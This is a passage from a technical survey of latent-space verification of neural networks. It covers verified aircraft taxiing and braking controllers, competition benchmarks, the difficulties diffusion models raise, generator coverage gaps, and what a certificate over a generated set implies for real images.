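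Cai and colleagues avoided this by analysing the motion together with the networks. They first added the equations of motion to the composed network as an extra layer. This failed for the aircraft because the verifier's first rough bounds on the steering angle were so wide that the tangent in the equations became infinite. They then used an exact analysis of the ReLU networks, which keeps each piece of the output as a linear function of the inputs, and enclosed the equations of motion between linear bounds.

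The second loss comes from rounding up to whole cells after each step. Cai and colleagues therefore unroll the system, joining several steps into one long network and rounding only at the end. Two steps of the taxiing system require two copies of the generator and the controller, and each copy has its own two latent inputs.

Both changes helped. Starting from one cell, the original method counted 55 cells as reachable after two steps. Analysing the motion together with the networks reduced this to 40, and unrolling two steps reduced it to 25. When Cai and colleagues repeated the proof that the aircraft approaches the centre line, the final region had 661 cells with the original method and 240 with two unrolled steps. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step version could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

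Using two steps instead of one gave more precision but raised the time to analyse all the cells from about 51 machine-hours to 3,955, or from roughly 11 seconds per cell to 14 minutes. Describing the aircraft in more detail would also take much more computation, because a third state variable with 128 intervals would multiply the number of cells by 128.

### Braking for a stopped car

Cai and colleagues also verified a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. The state is the car's speed and its distance to the vehicle, and the generator produces the view ahead from the distance and four latent numbers. One version uses 32 × 32 grey images and eight convolutional layers in total. The other uses colour images with 3,072 values each, 24 times as many as in the taxiing system. It has 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an image.

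The latent set is much narrower than in the taxiing proof. Each latent number comes from a standard normal distribution during training, but in the proof it varies only between −0.01 and 0.01. This box contains about four billionths of the latent distribution, so the proof covers very little of the variation in appearance the generator learned.

For the convolutional version at 20 decisions per second, the one-step method could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe, even those where the car was far away and almost stationary. Rounding causes this failure. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels at most 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, but each cell is 60 centimetres long. If the car can cross the edge of a cell at all, the analysis has to treat the whole next cell as reachable. Each further step adds another cell, until the reachable cells include the obstacle.

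Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 38.7% of the cells undecided. With the controller slowed to 5 decisions per second, simulations found collisions from 4.4% more cells, but the three-step analysis left only 3.5% of all cells undecided. The share of states proved safe therefore depends partly on how well the analysis suits the system, and a less safe controller can have a larger proved region.

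The version with attention layers left 7.8% of the cells undecided after three steps. Its analysis took about 3,600 machine-hours, compared with 374 for a convolutional version. Cai and colleagues conclude that scale remains an obstacle, and that changes such as wider latent ranges, more latent variables and sharper images would need better methods.

### Generators in the verification competition

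The annual verification competition includes three benchmarks with a generator, each made up of separate problems called instances.

The first benchmark again concerns the distance to a car ahead. A conditional GAN draws the car at a requested distance, and its discriminator, which also estimates distance, must return nearly the same number. The second benchmark is the learned shear of Wu and colleagues, followed by a digit classifier. Of the network's 792 inputs, 784 are the fixed pixels of the original digit, so only the eight latent numbers vary.

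The third builds on the taxiing network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) replaces that network with a set of simpler linear formulas, each valid in one region of the input space. The verifier must show that the real network stays within a stated distance of each formula.

The table gives the best results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and from Ladner and colleagues (2026). Network size is the total number of parameters (adjustable weights) in the generator and the network after it.

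| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Best in 2025 | Best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a car | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 (9 proofs, 12 counterexamples) | 20 of 21 (8 proofs, 12 counterexamples) |
| Sheared digits | 342,000 to 855,000 | 8 | 72 of 72 (65 proofs, 7 counterexamples) | 72 of 72 (64 proofs, 8 counterexamples) |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 (59 proofs, 1 counterexample) | 60 of 60 (59 proofs, 1 counterexample) |

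In 2026, six verifiers solved all the shear instances and nine solved all the taxiing instances, so these two smaller benchmarks no longer distinguish the leading tools. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, solved 61 of the 72 shear instances. The competition allows six hours for all 72, an average of five minutes each, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed up to 20 minutes per proof. Agreement between six tools makes the shear results more trustworthy than a count from a single program, although it does not confirm the earlier counts by Wu and colleagues.

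The car benchmark is harder. Two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved 20 instances in 2026. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and Vibecheck's developers made it with an AI coding agent in two months. Three tools solved every instance in 2025, but the small drop is not good evidence that verifiers got worse, since the instances and the rules for checking counterexamples can change between editions.

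The results also do not separate the instances by network size, and 12 of the 20 solved instances are counterexamples, so the table does not show that anything was proved for a network with 68 million parameters. Counterexamples are easier to obtain than proofs because running even a very large network on a single input is quick. In 2026, the verifier NNV found 11 counterexamples on this benchmark but completed no proofs.

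The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. Even a huge network can be manageable to verify over a narrow input set, because few ReLUs switch on or off within it. The same applies to the car benchmark, whose five inputs vary only within small ranges.

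By contrast, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties in a benchmark of two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers. Each has fewer than 80,000 parameters. The benchmark excludes images that simple linear bounds could already certify, which makes the success rate look lower. Another tool, ACT, reportedly proved all 200 properties. But the benchmark also excludes most images with known counterexamples, so its designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

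### What diffusion models add

Many current image generators are diffusion models. A GAN or a VAE makes an image in one pass through its network, while a diffusion model may need dozens of passes to remove the noise it starts from.

Each pass adds another copy of the network for the verifier to analyze, as each unrolled step does in the braking system. Cai and colleagues stopped at three steps. CROWN's running time grows with the square of the number of layers, so 50 passes would take about 2,500 times as long as one. The bounds would probably also become too loose to prove anything, because each pass starts from the widened output range of the previous one.

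Many of these networks contain attention layers, which multiply numbers that all depend on the image. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the layer computes x · x. The true result lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and returns [−1, 1]. Attention also uses exponentials and division to compute its weights, so the network is not piecewise linear and an exact method such as ExactLine does not apply.

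A third difficulty is that many diffusion models add fresh random noise after each pass. Each addition contains one random number per image value, and all of them influence the result, so a 64 × 64 colour image generated in 50 passes has about 600,000 random inputs. A user can fix all the noise in advance, but the certificate then holds only for that noise. Some samplers add no noise after the start, which leaves 12,288 latent dimensions in this example. The user can still choose a line or a small box in that space, though it may not correspond to any recognisable change.

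Giacomarra and colleagues obtained deterministic latent certificates for small diffusion models that generate routes in six passes. A route has far fewer values than a photograph, so this result does not show that the method would work for an image generator.

Randomized smoothing could in principle give a statistical guarantee for an image diffusion model, but it would be slow. A certificate based on 100,000 samples, with 50 passes per image, would run the denoising network five million times.

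Another option is to test without a proof. *SeFaR* (2026) describes a tool that changes one meaningful feature of an image at a time and checks whether the network then breaks a stated requirement. The features form trees, in which a broad feature branches into its kinds and parts. After each round, the tool can drop features that caused no failures and test the parts of those that did, so it might move from a car to its wheels.

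Such a search can help explain failures, and the complexity of the image generator affects only how long each test takes. Like any testing, it cannot rule out failures.

### Sizes of the verified systems

The table below compares systems with a usable measure of size. Some papers count neurons, and others count parameters or layers. For methods that leave the generator out of the proof, only the remaining network affects how hard verification is.

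| System | Generator | Classifier or controller | Latent set | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApproxLine, faces | 74,128 neurons | 24,676 neurons | Segment | Deterministic or probabilistic bounds |
| Inverted head, faces | Not in the proof | 72,000 ReLUs, most not in the proof | Segment | Deterministic |
| AuditAI | Not in the proof | 5 layers after the encoder | Box | Deterministic |
| Learned shear, digits | Up to 855,000 parameters with the classifier | Included with the generator | Box, 8 dimensions | Deterministic |
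| VeriFlow, small digits | 3 coupling layers | Up to 15 layers | Part of an ℓ1 ball, 100 dimensions | Deterministic |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,024 hidden neurons | 8 layers including the generator | Box, 2 dimensions plus the state | Deterministic |
| Emergency braking, colour images | 22 convolutional and 2 attention layers with the controller | Included with the generator | Box, 4 dimensions plus the state | Deterministic |
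| Certified guidance, diffusion | 6 passes | None; a formula checks the route | Box | Deterministic |
| LASSI, faces | Glow | 3,072 hidden neurons | Segment or ball of attribute changes | Statistical |
| Latent smoothing, birds | StyleGAN | ResNet-50 | Ball | Statistical |

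## What does a certificate mean when the generator is imperfect?

A latent-space proof covers the images G(z) for every code z in the latent set Z, whether or not a camera could record them. The generator can omit some real images, produce unrealistic ones, or change an object so much that its label no longer applies.

Suppose a generator adds fog to a photograph of a 30 km/h speed limit sign, and a user wants to certify that a classifier still reads the sign correctly. If the generator never learned to produce the glare that headlights cause in fog, the latent set omits glare and the proof does not cover it. A classifier that misreads every sign in glare can then still receive a certificate.

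If the generator maps some code in Z to an image with a dark smear across the number, the set contains an unrealistic image. A classifier that reads every sign correctly in real fog may still misread this image. If it does, the property is false, and no sound verifier can prove it.

If another latent code turns the 3 into an 8, the true label becomes "80", but the property still requires the classifier to output "30". A classifier that correctly outputs "80" therefore fails, and a certificate guarantees that the classifier gets this image wrong. Hanspal and Lomuscio saw such label changes along some latent dimensions, though less often along those trained to control a single attribute.

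A larger Z omits fewer real variations but usually contains more unrealistic images and changed labels. Wong and Kolter prefer a set that is too large when the classifier may face an attacker, because a set that is too small would understate what the attacker can do.

### Evidence that generators leave things out

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. A segmentation network assigned every pixel to one of 336 classes, such as bed or curtain, and the paper compared the average area of each class in the two sets. A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences.

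They also reduced the comparison to one number, the Fréchet segmentation distance:

‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^(1/2)).

Here μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the class areas, for generated (g) and training (t) images. The distance is zero when these match. For bedrooms, it was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the newest of the three. StyleGAN's images still had too few doors, wardrobes and people. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed only slightly, so chance does not explain the larger gaps.

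Averages do not show what happens to an individual photograph, so Bau and colleagues also searched the generator's possible outputs for the one closest to a given photograph. Searching through all 15 layers of Progressive GAN was too difficult, so they searched over the values that enter the later layers. Those layers can make every image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot draw an object, the whole generator cannot draw it either.

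The search recovered generated images almost perfectly, which suggests that its failures on real photographs come from the generator. In those failures, large human figures and fences disappeared rather than becoming blurred or distorted, while the rest of the scene remained. Someone who saw only the generated churches would have no reason to suspect these omissions. If a generator of street scenes left out pedestrians in the same way, a braking system could receive a certificate that covered only streets without pedestrians.

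*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) distinguishes a generator's precision, its ability to make plausible images, from its recall, its ability to reproduce the full variety of the data. One proposed explanation for low recall is that GAN training resembles minimising a divergence that penalises implausible images heavily and missing ones only mildly. When recall is low, a classifier can pass certification despite errors on real images that the generator doesn't produce. Low precision can also make a classifier that handles real images well fail because of errors on implausible ones.

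A 2025 survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, repeats the finding that GANs tend to omit whole classes of object. The measurements date from 2019 and do not show how much a current generator omits. However, they show that good-looking images are not evidence of good coverage, where coverage is the share of real variations that the generator reproduces closely from within the latent set.

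A conditional VAE also receives the original photograph, so the objects in it are less likely to vanish, but the model may still omit part of the change. Wong and Kolter search the latent ball for the closest match to a changed image by starting from the encoder's code and following the gradient for 50 steps. On their digits, this search reduced the average error from 0.29 to 0.11. A better search might find a closer image, so the distance found this way is an upper bound on the true distance.

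The average error was 0.005 for simulated corruptions of colour photographs and 0.006 for real changes in lighting. These are good averages, but the average would also be 0.005 if one variation in a hundred had an error of 0.5 and the rest had none.

### What Wong and Kolter prove about a learned set

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set S(x) should have for an original image x and a changed version x̃. The necessary subset property requires S(x) to contain an image within a chosen distance of x̃. The sufficient likelihood property requires the decoder to give x̃ at least a chosen likelihood, averaged over random codes from the latent ball. Robustness certificates depend mainly on the first property, while the second matters more for generating extra training images.

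Their first theorem assumes that training has succeeded for the pair in question. The average squared reconstruction error over the encoder's random codes is at most E, and the KL divergence between encoder and prior is at most K_i/2 in each latent dimension i. Let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share q of a standard normal distribution. Then a latent ball of radius

Br + √(ΣK_i)

around the prior's centre contains a code whose image has a squared distance of at most E/q from x̃. The constant B depends on the K_i and approaches 1 as they approach zero.

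The main step concerns the region around the encoder's centre that holds a share q of its codes. If every code there had a squared error above E/q, that region alone would contribute more than q × E/q = E to the average, which contradicts the assumption. So at least one code in the region has a squared error of E/q or less. The certificate uses a ball around the prior's centre instead, so the theorem adds √(ΣK_i) to allow for the distance between the two centres and multiplies r by B to allow for different spreads.

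Under the assumption, the close image certainly exists whatever the value of q, so the share q is not a confidence level. A larger q gives a smaller error bound but needs a larger ball. With eight latent dimensions and negligible KL terms, q = 0.5 gives a radius of 2.71 and a squared error of at most 2E, while q = 0.9 gives a radius of 3.66 and a squared error of at most 1.11E.

Wu and colleagues cite this theorem to support their much smaller latent sets. Even the widest, with a radius of 0.5, holds less than 0.05% of the prior, so the same argument only limits the squared error to about 2,000E. The theorem gives almost no assurance that such a small set contains a close copy of any particular real change.

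The second theorem limits the average squared error over the images in the ball to HE/q, where H grows exponentially with the K_i and with r. For the digit generator, which has 128 latent dimensions and an average KL divergence of 22.2, H exceeds 10³⁰⁰ if the divergence is spread evenly and the ball holds half of the prior. The measured average error was 0.54, far below the theorem's bound.

### Why a low average loss does not cover every image

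A generator can have a low average error over codes and still produce a very bad image for some of them. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero everywhere except for a triangular spike of height a and width 2/a². With a = 100, the error peaks at 100, yet its average over a standard normal code is below 0.01. The spike is at the centre of the distribution, so a smaller latent ball would still contain it. A random sample of codes would almost certainly miss the spike, but a verifier has to include it.

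In the generator for simulated corruptions, the largest error a search of the ball found was 0.17, compared with 0.005 for the closest image. Wong and Kolter caution that a large value is not necessarily a defect, because a good set contains images that are far apart, such as a digit turned to the left and the same digit turned to the right. The largest error therefore doesn't show how many images in the ball are unrealistic.

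The error is also averaged over training pairs. The theorem requires its assumption to hold for the particular pair, but Wu and colleagues describe it as a limit on the loss over the whole population. By Markov's inequality, a population average alone guarantees only that at most 10% of pairs have more than ten times the average error. Every pair with a rare change, such as fog under orange street lamps, could be among that 10%. The average places no limit on the error for a pair from outside the population, such as one photographed with a different camera.

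### When does a proof carry over to a real image?

A classifier's margin allows a real image to differ somewhat from a generated one without changing the predicted label. The limit on this difference follows from the definition of a Lipschitz constant. The derivation below is not a theorem from the papers on latent certificates.

Write M(x) for the margin on an image x. Suppose a verifier has proved that M(G(z)) ≥ m for every z in Z, and that M changes by at most L for each unit of ℓ2 distance in pixel space. Let x′ be a real image with the same correct label that lies within a distance b of G(z) for some z in Z. Then

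M(x′) ≥ M(G(z)) − L‖x′ − G(z)‖ ≥ m − Lb.

The classifier is therefore right on x′ whenever b is less than m/L. Any code in Z whose image is within b of x′ will do, so the user does not need to find the closest generated image. But the verifier has to output the lower bound m, not just "proved", and the user needs a guaranteed value of L.

For photographs, b is usually too large. The best separate decoder that Hanspal and Lomuscio trained for 64 × 64 faces had an ℓ2 error of about 5.7, whereas Cohen and colleagues certified about half of their ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. For b to fall to 0.5, the typical error would have to be 0.0045 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

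Smaller images are more promising, because b grows with the square root of the number of values. The images in the aircraft taxiing proof have 128 pixels, so an error of 0.05 per pixel gives a distance of only 0.57. Wong and Kolter measured an average error of 0.005 on 32 × 32 colour images, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.9 if it is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1.

When m − Lb is negative, the classifier may still be right, because L is set by the most damaging change of each size and a decoder's blur may be much less harmful. An invertible encoder avoids the problem, but only for images whose codes lie in the verified set.

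Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, prove a related result for randomized smoothing. They train a network to imitate a transformation that has no convenient formula, such as zoom blur, and certify a smoothed classifier against the imitation. If the imitation stays within an ℓ2 distance ε of the true transformation, and ε is small enough, the certified radius R shrinks at worst to

R(1 − Aε).

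R is measured in units of the transformation's strength, and A depends on the imitating network but not on the classifier. For example, with A = 2 and ε = 0.1, the radius shrinks by 20%.

Hao and colleagues conclude that the effect of this error is negligible in practice. After correcting for it, they report a certified accuracy of 44.6% for zoom blur and 45.3% for pixelation on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They can measure ε well because software can compute the true transformation at any strength. But comparing examples only estimates ε, and the theorem needs it to hold for every image and strength the certificate covers. This comparison isn't possible for a turning head, because no program can compute the true image.

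### How many real variations does the latent set miss?

A user who cannot bound b for every real image can use basic statistics to derive an estimate of how often the generator misses. The user chooses a tolerance b, collects 500 real variations that played no part in training the generator or choosing Z, and searches Z for a match to each. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of finding a generated image within b every time would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% at p = 0.6%, so if all 500 searches succeed, the miss rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence.

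A few misses do not ruin the estimate. With five misses among the 500, the limit rises to about 2.1%.

The 500 variations have to be independent. If they are 25 photographs each of 20 people, and the generator handles some people well and others badly, the sample may be only slightly more informative than 20 independent observations. Twenty observations without a miss only limit the miss rate to 14%. This limit also applies only to the distribution that the photographs came from, so testing on 500 foggy mornings in one city does not limit the miss rate in another.

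A low miss rate and the margin argument together limit the classifier's error on real images. If every original image in this distribution has a certificate with m greater than Lb, then with 95% confidence the classifier is right on at least 99.4% of real variations. If only a tenth of the originals have such certificates, all the misses could fall within that tenth, so the upper limit on the miss rate for certified images rises from 0.6% to 6%.

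For one classifier and one source of images, testing the classifier directly is simpler than using a latent certificate and just as strong. The user could run the classifier on the same 500 photographs and, if it made no mistakes, conclude that its error rate is below 0.6%, without a generator or a verifier. The latent certificate has an advantage when the user wants to check many classifiers, because the miss rate is a property of the generator and does not have to be estimated from a new sample for each classifier. The direct test would become unreliable if the user repeatedly chose the classifier that did best on the same 500 photographs. The certificate also protects against an attacker who searches the generated set for a failure.

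### Statistical bounds on the gap

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that takes a probability chosen by the user and returns a distance. For example, given 500 held-out variations, it sorts their distances to their closest generated images and uses the 476th smallest as a limit. A new variation stays within this limit with probability at least 95%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the held-out and new variations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are independent draws from one source. The limit can serve as b in the margin argument.

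Published work applies the method more to controllers and predictions than to images. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) considers controllers that act on camera images and are too large to verify. For the proof, it replaces the large controller with a simpler one that receives the vehicle's state instead of an image. Its method runs both controllers from the same starting points and records the largest difference between their actions in each pair of runs. Conformal prediction then uses these maxima to bound the largest difference in a new pair.

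A function supplies the image for each state in those runs. If that function is a generator or a simulator, the limit covers the difference between the two controllers but not the difference between its images and those from a real camera.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the approach to a learned model of a small robot's motion, and extends it to any property that can be expressed as a single number. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a network predicts, in a latent space, what a robot's planned movements will lead to. The robot carries out the plan only if the predicted probability of a spill stays below a threshold, and otherwise switches to a fallback controller. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the chance of accepting a plan that causes a spill is at most a chosen α.

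These limits require new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, so they fail if the weather changes or an attacker chooses the case. A deterministic certificate holds against an attacker who can choose any code in Z, but once a conformal limit connects it to real images, the combined guarantee holds only for images that arise in the same way as the calibration data.

### What a counterexample can reveal

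When a proof fails, many verifiers return a latent code that violates the property. Wu and colleagues propose that a person inspect the image generated from that code. If the image is realistic and the original label still fits, the error is in the classifier. If the image is unrealistic, the error is in the generator, and the code identifies a region where the generator needs more training data. If the image shows a different kind of object, the latent set is too large or its direction is wrong, and the user should change the specification.

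This turns verification into a cycle of proving, inspecting and repairing. Wu and colleagues compare it to industrial practice, where verification teams keep revising their specifications with the engineers who build the product. They also want people to check samples of the generated changes, not just the counterexamples.

| Fault | Effect on the proof | Does a counterexample reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
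| The set omits a real variation | A classifier that fails on real images can pass | No |
| The set contains an unrealistic image | A good classifier can fail | Yes, if the classifier gets the image wrong |
| The true label changes | A classifier that follows the change fails; one that ignores it can pass | Only if the classifier changes its answer |

Counterexamples therefore cannot reveal which images the generator omits, since each is an image that the generator can make. A generator that produced only easy images would give many successful proofs and few counterexamples. Finding omissions requires real photographs, as in the coverage measurements.

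Inspection also takes judgement. A person can recognise a smear across a road sign but may not be able to tell whether a particular pattern of fog could occur. The image they inspect may also not be what the verifier analysed. With the inverted encoder of Hanspal and Lomuscio, only about a third of the counterexamples for faces still fooled the classifier after decoding. In that setup, a face may look wrong because of a decoder fault that had no effect on the proof.

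### What is "certified"?

Researchers disagree about how much a certificate should imply. Yuan and colleagues make the strongest claim, presenting GCert as the first sound and complete certification under a range of real-world changes and writing that a certified network is "robust to those unseen or adversarial inputs". This is true along the chosen segment, but it extends to a new photograph only if the photograph is close enough to the segment's images that the difference stays within the margin. Their tests of whether the generated changes are correct and diverse make the claim more plausible, but do not bound that distance.

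Wu and colleagues defend a more modest reading, in which the certificate is a proof about a model of the world. They point out that a mismatch between specification and reality is common in formal verification and often unavoidable. For example, a proof that an aircraft stays on the runway relies on equations of motion that leave out gusts of wind. On this reading, a latent certificate is as legitimate as any other formal proof, and improving the generator is a separate task.

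An imperfect generator is only partly comparable to an imperfect equation of motion, because its omissions are harder to find. Engineers can see that an equation has no term for wind and decide whether that matters, but they can't tell from a generator's weights that it leaves out pedestrians. A pixel ball is a crude specification, but anyone can check whether it contains a given image. For a latent set, the same check requires searching for a latent code that generates the image, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A learned specification therefore needs more measurement than a written one before people rely on it.

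Hanspal and Lomuscio call it a "valid concern" that nothing guarantees a latent specification is complete, and say this is why verifiers seldom use one. They still argue that a proof over the set it describes is worth more than tests. This is true however good or bad the generator is, as long as the tests sample the same generator.

Mirman and colleagues suggested treating the certificate as a check on whether two networks agree. This is the most cautious interpretation. It requires no coverage measurement, but it gives no assurance about real images.

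A stricter view is that "certified" is misleading unless someone has measured how well the generator matches real conditions. A buyer who reads that a system is "certified against fog" will think of fog on a road, but the proof may cover only a small latent box learned from software-generated fog. The mathematics may be flawless even if the description misleads. The objection seems right for any claim about real conditions, because the system can fail in conditions the generator omits while the proof remains valid. The objection is weaker when a paper names the generator and the latent set in its claim, as in "correct on every image that G produces from Z".

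Katz and colleagues come close to satisfying the stricter view, because they verified the controller and also measured their generator's coverage, though only on training images.
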